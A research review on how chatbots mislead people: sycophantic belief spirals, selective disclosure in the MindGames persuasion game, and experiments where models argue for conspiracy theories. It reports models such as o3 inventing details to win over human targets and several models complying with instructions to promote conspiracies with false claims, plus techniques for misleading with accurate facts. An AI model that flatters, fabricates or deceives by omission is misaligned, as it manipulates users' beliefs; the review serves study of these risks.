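In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found similar results for naive users with a fabricating bot. Informed users spiraled less than 0.2% of the time. Konigsberg then added a friend who talks with the user afterward and takes the user's reports at face value. When a naive user's bot was always sycophantic and could fabricate, the friend's belief in the truth ended up 11.4 percentage points lower than when the bot was impartial. With a factual bot, the difference was only 1.6 points.

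Informed users who had talked to the fabricating bot did 85% to 95% as much damage to the friend's beliefs as naive users did. Konigsberg attributes this to moderate-sounding beliefs not putting a friend on guard, but the simulated friend is never on guard against anyone. A simpler explanation is that informed users learned little from a bot they distrusted. Their beliefs stayed near 50%, while naive users became confident, some of them in the truth and others in a falsehood, so on average both groups had about equally little truth to pass on. When informed users had talked to the factual bot, the effect on the friend was too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the idea that informed users keep learning from selected facts.

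Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replace the rounds with an equation for how the user's belief changes continuously. Leaving out random noise, it is

dH/dt = −Θ(H) + aH − kμ

Here H is the logarithm of her odds on the false belief, and Θ(H) is the pull of her own prior tendencies. The number a combines how much the bot echoes her with how much she likes flattery, μ is how authentic the bot's sources are, and k is how much weight she gives them. More authentic sources normally push H down. For a bot that selects true facts to suit her, Ghosh and colleagues set μ equal to −bH, where b is positive. The last term then becomes +kbH, which strengthens the feedback. As a result, the more she trusts the bot's citations, the faster she spirals. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from data on users, but it shows why requiring a chatbot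 to cite real sources might not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users start several separate conversations with slightly different leanings and check whether the bot's evidence changes sides.

### Tests with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026) ran the closest test with real people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and the chatbot supplied the sequence for the next round. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

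| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instructions on choosing (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

All the sequences in the first three conditions were examples of the rule. People whose sequences were chosen to fit their guess ended up more confident and less likely to be right than people given random sequences. The model with no instructions on how to choose had much the same effect as the one told to confirm. A chatbot that used the guess to contradict people lowered their confidence, so knowing the guess did not have to be harmful. However, the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting was not statistically significant. Dropout may have distorted the confidence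 figures, because 16.1% of people given random sequences left without a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Another limitation is that people don't have strong prior beliefs about a number puzzle.

The evidence about opinions is similar. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts drove this effect, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, the same mistake the naive user makes in the simulation.

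The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market, and recorded which way each person leaned beforehand. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chat, and made answers to objective questions more accurate. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence but still did not push people further apart than having no chat.

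These findings are compatible with the simulation. Conlon and Schwardmann compare a slanted adviser with no adviser, while Chandra and colleagues compare a slanted adviser with an impartial one. Most naive users of the simulated factual bot also end up closer to the truth than they started. The harm is that more users would have done so with an impartial bot, and that some become confident in a falsehood.

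The simulated spirals also take many more rounds than a typical experiment allows. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed real chat logs from people with delusions and found that a statistical model in which the chatbot and user influence each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but these chatbots could say false things.

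### Warning the user

The informed user in the simulation knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses what to say, which is far more than a warning label could tell anyone. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict in their life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it and made it seem less objective, but had no statistically clear effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A stronger banner, which added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being, did no better.

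A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error include a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The chatbot also worked mainly by taking the user's side, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a warning that a chatbot may be leaving out facts. Users may learn more from experience than from a banner. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because regular users had learned to expect some sycophancy and allow for it.

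## A persuasion game in which the speaker may withhold but not lie

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who were too similar for a speaker with a fixed aim to benefit from knowing about them. In MindGames, a game built by Moore and colleagues, listeners differ in what they know and want. The persuader either sees what the listener knows and wants or has to find it out, while the facts and the aim stay the same. This makes the game the most direct test of whether a listener model helps a speaker who may state only true facts.

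### One game

Each game is about a policy question, such as how to develop AI or whether a school should stop serving meat. Each of three proposals increases, decreases or does not change each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The listener, or target, likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for every change the target welcomes and loses a point for every change the target dislikes. The persuader knows all nine facts and can send eight messages of up to 300 characters. The target knows five of the facts at the start and counts the missing ones as zero.

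The game below adapts an example from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* and fills in, for illustration, which facts the target already knows. The target likes all three attributes, and the persuader wants it to choose A.

| | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | No effect | Increases (hidden from target) | No effect |
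| Proposal B | No effect | Increases (hidden from target) | Increases (hidden from target) |
| Proposal C | Decreases (hidden from target) | No effect | Increases |

The target's scores change as the persuader discloses the hidden facts.

| What the target has heard | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, it keeps its earlier choice) |
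| A increases speed, C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four hidden facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to disclose the advantage of A and the drawback of C while saying nothing about B. Praising A is not enough, and a target that is told everything chooses B. The researchers generated every game with this structure, so whenever the persuader wins, the target makes a different choice than it would with full information.

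The target may still end up better off than it began. In this example, A is really worth 1 point to the target and C is worth 0, so the persuader moved it from the worst proposal to the middle one. But the target is harmed, because an honest adviser would have moved it to the best one.

Which two facts will persuade the target depends on its values. If it disliked development speed, learning that A increases speed would make A less appealing. The researchers varied the targets' values at random, so some targets dislike student achievement or public trust in AI, and a persuader can't rely on what most people want. In the formal models, knowing the listener helped most when listeners differed most, so a listener model has a good chance of being useful in this game.

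### Success against a scripted target

In the first experiment, the target was a program that followed these rules exactly. Another model, GPT-4o, read each message to identify which facts the persuader had disclosed or asked about, and the program replied with stock sentences. The program truthfully answered questions about its information and preferences, but it disclosed nothing unless asked and ignored rhetoric. It was also a naive listener, and Moore and colleagues prevented persuaders from giving it false information.

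The persuaders were 124 people recruited online and several language models. OpenAI's o1-preview and its successor o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Persuader | Saw the target's knowledge and values | Had to find them out |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 10% to 20% (the reported figures differ) |
| People | 22% | 29% |

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. If the persuader draws n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

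(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts. The bracketed term is the chance that, if the draws avoid those, they include both needed facts. The result is 2.5% for two draws, peaks at about 7.5% for six, and falls to 3.4% for twelve, because a persuader who says that much will almost certainly reveal B.

When o3 had to find out what the target knew and valued, it did no better than a persuader speaking at random. It won about ten times as often when it could see this information. This is strong evidence that a listener model can help a speaker limited to true facts, and that a language model can use such a model to decide what to leave out.

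The same information made no statistically significant difference to people's scores. A player has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully take in the instructions. Some participants won every game and others won none. Older models without the extra reasoning step, including GPT-4o, also won 20% of games or fewer when they could see everything about the target, whereas DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70%. Knowing about the listener therefore helps only if the speaker can use that knowledge to choose which facts to reveal.

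### Using a listener model and acquiring one

The reasoning models could use a listener model they were given, but they were bad at building one. When people had to find out about the target themselves, they asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked slightly fewer questions, 4.7 on average, but disclosed more than twice as many facts, 5.3.

The timing was poor too. In one published game, the target disliked all three attributes, and o3 opened by praising proposal A for increasing two of them. It disclosed four facts in its first message but didn't ask about the target's preferences until its fourth. Later it claimed that A's effect on safety was worth about ten units and the other effects about three. The game specified no such sizes, and the program ignored them.

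Moore and colleagues found the same habit in o1-preview. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of the games where the model had to find out the target's knowledge and values, it disclosed so much that the target settled on its best proposal and could no longer be persuaded to change. This almost never happened when the model could see that information. People also gained more from longer conversations. None had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

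To find out what limited the models, Moore and colleagues changed the instructions. A hint that the persuader might ask about the target's preferences did not help. Showing o1-preview an example of a well-played game raised its success from 20% to 60%. Replacing free conversation with a menu that made it choose between asking and disclosing raised its success to 80%, about as high as when it could see everything. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. The models without extended reasoning asked more questions in these versions but won no more often, so they failed to use the answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because each version had only 20 games per model, but o1-preview's gain with the menu is too large to be due to chance.

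The reasoning models therefore failed as much from habit as from lack of ability, and a developer could easily get around this. Attaching a customer profile to each conversation, or having the chatbot ask a few questions before it recommends anything, puts the model in the easier condition.

### People as targets

The second experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* replaced the program with human targets. Each target was given a set of values to act on and earned a dollar for each game in which they made the best choice. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a short survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

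| Targets | Persuader | Saw the target's knowledge and values | Had to find them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% of 35 games | 51% of 43 games |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% of 62 games | 34% of 44 games |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% of 18 games | 43% of 23 games |
| People with their own values | People | 54% of 48 games | 37% of 57 games |

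The most striking result is that o3 won 51% of games with assigned values, after winning only 6% against the program in the same condition. It asked an average of 0.4 questions per game. Its win rate rose to 66% when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but with so few games the increase was not statistically significant.

With targets' own values, the increase from 43% to 94% is based on few games, 10 wins in 23 compared with 17 in 18. The researchers had planned to drop any game in which the target's first choice did not match the stated or estimated values. This removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third, including 65 of the 83 in which o3 could see the target's survey answers. When the researchers put those games back, the benefit to o3 of seeing the answers was no longer statistically significant. However, some of the restored targets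 may have wanted A from the start, which weakens this check. The experiments with people therefore give only weak evidence that o3 gained from knowing its listener.

The revised version of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* finds a significant advantage for o3 over human persuaders in only one of the two conditions, where persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values. An earlier abstract reported that language models outperformed people across all conditions.

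### What changed people's minds

The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing the facts in each conversation with a human target. In the second experiment, where the persuader had to find out about the target, o3 won 51% of games, but the same facts would have won over the program in 2%. Human persuaders won 34% of games, and their facts would also have won over the program in 2%. Well-chosen facts therefore explain very little of their success.

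One explanation is that people may go along with the other player when two options are tied. In the game above, the program stays with C after hearing that A increases speed, because A and C are then worth the same, but a person might switch to A. This would also explain why people seldom made a worse choice than the program. They made the same choice in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them once all the facts were counted, as when a target moves from C to A. Even so, they rarely reached the best proposal. Targets earned an average of nine cents, although participants played an average of 2.7 games and each best choice was worth a dollar.

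Another explanation, which matters more for the claim about true statements, is that o3 could invent details when it talked to people. In a game about school lunches, a target preferred a proposal that would improve animal welfare and widen the choice of meals. With no information about this target, o3 replied that too many options lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays, which would wipe out most of the savings, and the target changed sides. In a game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect an attribute, so these details came from o3. Its scores against people therefore don't measure how well it misleads with true statements.

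The researchers suggest that o3 may also have persuaded people by overwhelming them with information. Its messages averaged around 250 characters, compared with 80 to 100 for human persuaders. Their own analysis gives this explanation little support. After controlling for whether the persuader was o3 or a human, longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment, and the number of distinct facts disclosed made no clear difference in either experiment.

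### Does persuasion need a listener model?

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* concludes from all three experiments that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand what others believe and want, and *planning theory of mind* is the ability to use that understanding to change what they think or do. On this reading, o3 has learned which arguments tend to go with success, without working out how a particular person's beliefs and wishes would lead to a choice.

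The paper gives several other possible reasons why o3 won only 6% of its games against the program. o3 may plan poorly over many steps or lose track of what the target has already heard. GPT-4o may also have misread o3's messages. In a check of 74 messages against a human reader, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact, though it never reported a disclosure that wasn't there. But misreadings can't be the main cause, because GPT-4o also read o3's messages in the set of games in which o3 won 65% of the time.

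A more serious possibility is that o3 learned little because the program never volunteered anything, while people constantly reveal things about themselves. Asking which option would do most for the environment reveals a value, for example, and asking how plan A would affect technology shows that the person doesn't know. Models learn from conversations between people who mostly cooperate, so a partner who answers only direct questions may be unusually hard for them. If so, the first experiment understates how much o3 could learn about a real person without asking. The researchers reply that if o3 had used such clues to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the program too, and they rarely did.

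That reply is persuasive for this game, but it leaves open how a model would behave if it had to rely on the right facts. With human targets, o3 could win through ties, invented details and appeals to new values, so it had little reason to choose its facts carefully. A speaker confined to the truth by its instructions or by fact-checkers would lose some of these options. These experiments don't show whether it would then ask more questions or win less often.

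### Newer models

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and much stronger models have followed, so o3's 6% is a poor guide to what a current system could find out by asking. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six other models on a related skill. The model had to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, it could make a character believe that a clock was still in the cupboard by sending her out before moving the clock. This is selective disclosure without words, since the false belief comes from what the character did and did not see.

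GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform a group of 40 people, although its performance varied more across settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on tasks that involved false beliefs, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. All the models, like the people, succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high on tasks with a false belief as on tasks with only true ones.

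The result for GPT-5 makes it less likely that an inability to plan several steps ahead would hold back newer models in MindGames. But GPT-5 had arranged everything the characters witnessed, and their beliefs followed directly from that. It never had to ask them anything, so its task was closer to the condition in which o3 had won 65% of games. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* provides contrary evidence from a game in which players give hints that a teammate should understand and an eavesdropper should not. Language models did worse than people on key measures, and in variants based on two classic psychology experiments, leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models. Newer models can evidently improve at one kind of reasoning about other minds without improving at others.

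### How people mislead with true examples

The targets in MindGames had little reason for suspicion. The program accepted every fact it received as true, and the human targets had instructions to listen to the other player. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) studied what people do when the listener may be wary.

Participants played a pirate who knows which of four maps shows where treasure lies. An explorer sees the same maps and wants to find the real one. The pirate must give a hint by marking a few spots that really contain treasure. In each round the participant chose one of three hints. A helpful hint ruled out every map but the real one, and an uninformative hint fitted all four maps equally well. A misleading hint resembled the outline of a wrong map, so a trusting explorer would probably pick that map.

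A misleading hint can still help the explorer, because its true spots sometimes rule out wrong maps. If a hint rules out two of the four maps, an explorer who ignores the suggestive outline and guesses between the remaining two will be right half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Participants took this into account. The more maps the misleading hint ruled out, the more often they gave the uninformative one instead.

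They also considered how much the explorer trusted them, but only when told outright. In the first experiment, 120 students learned that between one and five of the six pirates in their crew were deceivers and that the explorer knew the number. This made no clear difference to their choices, because they either didn't manage to work out how much the explorer would trust them or didn't bother to. In the second, the instructions stated whether the explorer expected the hint to come from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people in the analysis misled far more often when the explorer expected a teammate, although the uninformative hint remained the most popular choice overall. o3 also used a fact about the listener when it was stated plainly.

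Ransom and colleagues explain the choices with a rule much like the one for the speaker in the rational speech act model:

P(hint | true map) ∝ P(explorer believes in the true map | hint)^α

A helpful pirate has a positive α and favors hints that lead the explorer to the true map. A careless pirate has an α of zero and picks hints at random. A deceptive pirate has a negative α and favors hints that leave the explorer least likely to believe in the true map. A trusting explorer assumes the pirate is either helpful or careless. If a deceptive pirate reveals spots that trace the outline of a wrong map, she infers that he chose them with care and becomes more confident in that map. An explorer who expects deception doesn't draw this conclusion, so a deceptive pirate does better to reveal as little as possible to her.

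The explorers in these experiments were imaginary, so the results show how people try to mislead but not whether they succeed. In *Where the truth lies*, Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019) then tested people in both roles, again in a task that ruled out lying. They found two patterns of behavior. One group judged the other player's intentions from the context and the message. Senders in this group were more likely to mislead, and receivers were easier to mislead. The other group was equally cautious in every situation.

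## Conversations in which a model argues for a falsehood using accurate claims

o3 could invent details when it played MindGames against people, so its wins don't show how far true statements alone can mislead someone. Costello and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argue for or against conspiracy theories, first with permission to lie and then with an instruction to stay accurate. The first three experiments, whose plans they registered in advance, involved 2,724 Americans. A fourth tested newer models on 1,272 more.

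### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Common choices were theories about the September 11 attacks, the Kennedy assassination and COVID-19. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model, sending up to ten messages, and then rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false.

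The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued and even if the theory was false.

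Two other models checked the facts. GPT-4 split each reply into factual claims, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model connected to a search engine, looked each one up and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

### What the truth instruction changed

Without the instruction, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.7 points with the retrained model and 11.9 points with the standard one, and arguing against it lowered belief by about as much. With the instruction, arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.8 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.2. Claims on both sides then averaged about 90 out of 100.

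Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In the third experiment, its first reply made no attempt to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it had been told to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in such conversations.

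If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.8, the remaining 85.2% must have raised it by about 8 points:

0.852 × 8.1 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8

This agrees with the researchers' estimate that, when the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 mainly to the model's failure to comply. By this arithmetic, noncompliance explains only about half of the drop, and weaker persuasion explains the rest.

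The 4.8-point figure therefore describes what happens when a developer adds a truth instruction to GPT-4o, and 8 points is closer to what a speaker achieves if it stays mostly accurate and keeps to its aim. The 8-point figure may be somewhat too high as a general estimate, because the model may have complied more often when the theory was easy to defend. To allow for this, the researchers also looked only at conversations in which the model would have been willing to argue either side. Promoting a theory was still about 3 points less effective than debunking it, although the margin of error around that difference nearly included zero.

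### Accurate facts for a false conclusion

A speaker who wants to persuade someone that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy can say that a committee of the US Congress concluded in 1979 that one probably had. This is true, and a fact-checker would give it a high score. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected that evidence in 1982. A listener who hears only the first fact will overestimate how much official support the theory has.

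Costello and colleagues believe that their truth-constrained model paltered by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. In their view, the truth of each claim may be weak evidence that the conclusion it supports is true. Restricting the model to facts weakened the effect but did not remove it, as with the simulated fact-only chatbot.

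In the most accurate quarter of each experiment's conversations, promoting the theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. So even a model with permission to lie was persuasive in the conversations where it lied least. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign each conversation's accuracy. Accuracy varied from theory to theory, and a theory with many true facts in its favor may be both easier to argue for accurately and easier to believe.

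The difference between 11.5 and 5.1 is puzzling, because both figures come from the standard model at its most accurate. The accurate conversations in the second experiment may still have contained more false claims than those in the third. The third experiment's accurate conversations may also include some in which the model had switched to debunking.

Another possible reason is that the model was instructed to aim for "factual veracity/logical accuracy" as well as persuasion. A model that follows this instruction closely should avoid misleading inferences as well as false statements. A company might get a larger effect than 4.8 or even 8 points by telling a model to mislead people as much as it could without saying anything false, but these experiments don't test that instruction.

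In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with models that argued for an assigned answer and were free to lie. Models assigned a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. The odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 1.6 times as high when the model used misleading statements, after controlling for its other tactics. This is only a correlation, and misleading statements in the opening message did not predict success.

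Some falsehoods are also hard to support with true statements. One question in the same study was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day had been half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations, even without an instruction to be truthful. A speaker arguing for a conspiracy theory about a real event has far more true material to use, such as official mistakes and documents that governments once kept secret. A truthful speaker's ability to mislead will therefore depend on the subject, however much the speaker knows about the listener.

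### What the accuracy scores miss

A set of claims can have an average score of 90 and still include a false one. For example, nine claims could score 100 and one could score 0, and the false claim might produce most of the persuasive effect. The effect of 4.8 points is therefore evidence about sets of claims that are mostly true, and false claims may account for an unknown part of it.

Because the scoring model checked each claim separately, it could catch an invented document but not an omitted one. It may also have wrongly marked down some true claims because they were misleading. The human raters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also found this kind of judgment hard, and agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations.

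The researchers also did not work out what each participant would have believed with all the relevant facts. They treated a rise in belief as a move away from the truth. This is reasonable for most conspiracy theories but less certain for a few of the subjects that participants chose, such as the origin of COVID-19, which is still partly in dispute.

### Explanations for false verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied a simpler situation. They showed 589 people true and false news headlines, which an AI system then labelled true or false, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3. On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The study doesn't test the effect of true statements alone, because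 every deceptive explanation came with a false verdict. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict, such as one that used a report of a bus tour as proof of a different event, produced 0.35 less belief in false headlines than those that did. A speaker who states only truths has to use this weaker kind of explanation to argue for a falsehood, because a valid argument from true premises always has a true conclusion. The researchers' labels deserve some caution. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version that also used trivia, includes an example that treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are orange.

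### Correcting the belief afterward

Costello and colleagues did not want to leave people believing in conspiracy theories, so participants whose chatbot had argued for one then talked to a second chatbot. The second chatbot had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and its task was to rebut every incorrect point and give the participant ways to think critically about such claims in future.

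Afterward, participants typically believed the theory less than they had before the experiment began. Belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment, where the first chatbot had kept mostly to accurate claims. The second chatbot often had no false claim to correct there, so it had to supply the facts the first had left out. For example, a listener who had heard only about the 1979 committee would need to hear about the 1982 panel.

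The correction roughly shows what participants would have believed with more of the facts, and suggests that the first conversation had moved them away from those beliefs. The second chatbot also argued for one side and had the last word, so the correction isn't a neutral benchmark. Still, participants in the fourth experiment who received a correction after a debunking conversation kept their lower belief in the theory, which makes it less likely that a correction simply turns people against whatever the first chatbot said.

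The conditions for correction were nearly ideal, because it came immediately and from a system with full information about what the participant had heard and the first chatbot's assigned side. Someone misled in a private conversation may never learn that they were misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who saw the right answer after each conversation learned to distrust a model that always argued for a wrong answer, and it persuaded them only 21% of the time in the last conversation. Participants who didn't see the answers followed it 48% of the time. The models in that study could make false statements, which ought to be easier to notice than a missing fact.

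It is also unclear whether participants would have suspected the chatbot on their own, because the evidence is mixed. In the third experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as slightly more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and their trust in AI rose modestly more after talking to the promoting chatbot. But in a combined analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side, people rated the debunking chatbot clearly higher and trusted AI slightly more after talking to it.

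### Newer models

In the fourth experiment, four newer models were told to argue for or against a theory and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they had to argue for it.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
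| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. GPT-4o sometimes behaved similarly under the truth instruction, but GPT-5.2 did so far more often, even with explicit permission to lie. Developers can therefore train a capable model to resist this kind of request, but the results for the other three models show that developers don't always do so. All four companies have since released stronger models, and these results don't show how those would behave.

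Among the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to show that accuracy helped Claude, which may differ from the others in many other ways. In political conversations, the methods that make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can make far fewer false claims without becoming less persuasive.

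People were more careful about what they would repeat in public. Participants in the fourth experiment drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share something that might be false. A misleading conversation may therefore change what a person believes without changing much of what they say publicly.

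### What the model knew about the participant

In every condition of these experiments, the model knew which theory the participant was unsure about and could learn more from each reply. The experiments measure how well a model can mislead with mostly accurate claims. They can't show how much of that success depends on a listener model, because no condition withheld information about the participant.

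Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues combined the four experiments and estimated, for each participant, the difference in final belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent AI users changed theirs less, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that regular users learn to allow for a chatbot's slant.

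Political identification, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference to how far people's views moved. The data that campaigns usually hold about voters would have been little help in finding the people who were easiest to mislead, but a question about how much they trusted AI would have helped. These averages don't show which arguments changed people's views. Two people of different ages could be equally easy to persuade but respond to different facts.

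## Experiments on tailored single messages

If people of different ages or parties respond to different arguments, a speaker who knows their age or party could gain by sending each group its own message. Experiments on microtargeting test this, usually with a single message that takes a minute or less to read.

### What tailoring adds

In most of these experiments, participants first report traits such as age, political party or personality. A language model uses these traits to write a tailored message about an issue, and writes a generic message without them. The researchers randomly assign each person to read the tailored message, the generic one or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions about the issue.

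Call the average attitude after a tailored message T, after a generic message G, and with no message C. The tailored message has an effect of T − C, but part of that would have happened without any personal data. The gain from the data is

(T − C) − (G − C) = T − G

If tailored messages shift opinion by five points and a generic message would have shifted it by six, using personal data reduced the effect by one point. A campaign that sees only the five-point shift may still conclude that microtargeting works.

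Some experiments have no generic message and compare the tailored message with one written for a different kind of person. They measure T − W, where W is the average attitude after the wrongly tailored message. This difference can be large because the right tailoring helps or because the wrong tailoring puts people off. Only a comparison with G can separate these two effects.

These experiments measure agreement with a policy, ratings of a message, donations or clicks, but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate. None of them gives the writer a fixed set of true facts to choose from. They are therefore evidence about whether knowing the listener helps a persuader in general. A truthful persuader might gain less from knowing the listener, because there may be no true fact that suits a given listener. A truthful persuader might also gain more, because someone who can invent a convincing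 detail has less need to know which real one would work.

### Choosing among existing advertisements

Before researchers had language models write the messages, they tested whether a campaign could be more persuasive by matching finished advertisements to different people. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive of these tests, described by MIT News in *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, over 23,000 people watched either no advertisement or one of many video advertisements about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income. A machine-learning model used their responses to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, over 5,000 new people saw the advertisement that the model picked for them, the one that had done best overall, or a random one.

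Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Targeting by more attributes, up to four, added no further benefit. The 70% is relative to a modest effect. If the best single advertisement raised support by three percentage points, for example, targeting would add about two more. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

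This is the clearest success for political targeting, and its listener model came from measurements of how thousands of similar people had responded to each advertisement. A language model that writes a new message for a 40-year-old Republican has to predict the response without such measurements. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that campaigns also struggle to collect this kind of data, because they rarely learn whether an advertisement changed a vote, while a shop can see whether someone bought the product.

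### Personality

In 2024, researchers began to report that language models could tailor messages to personality. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, which is how much people seek out new ideas and experiences. In two studies, 440 and then 804 people in the UK rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. People found an advertisement slightly more persuasive if its text suited their level of openness. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 on a five-point scale.

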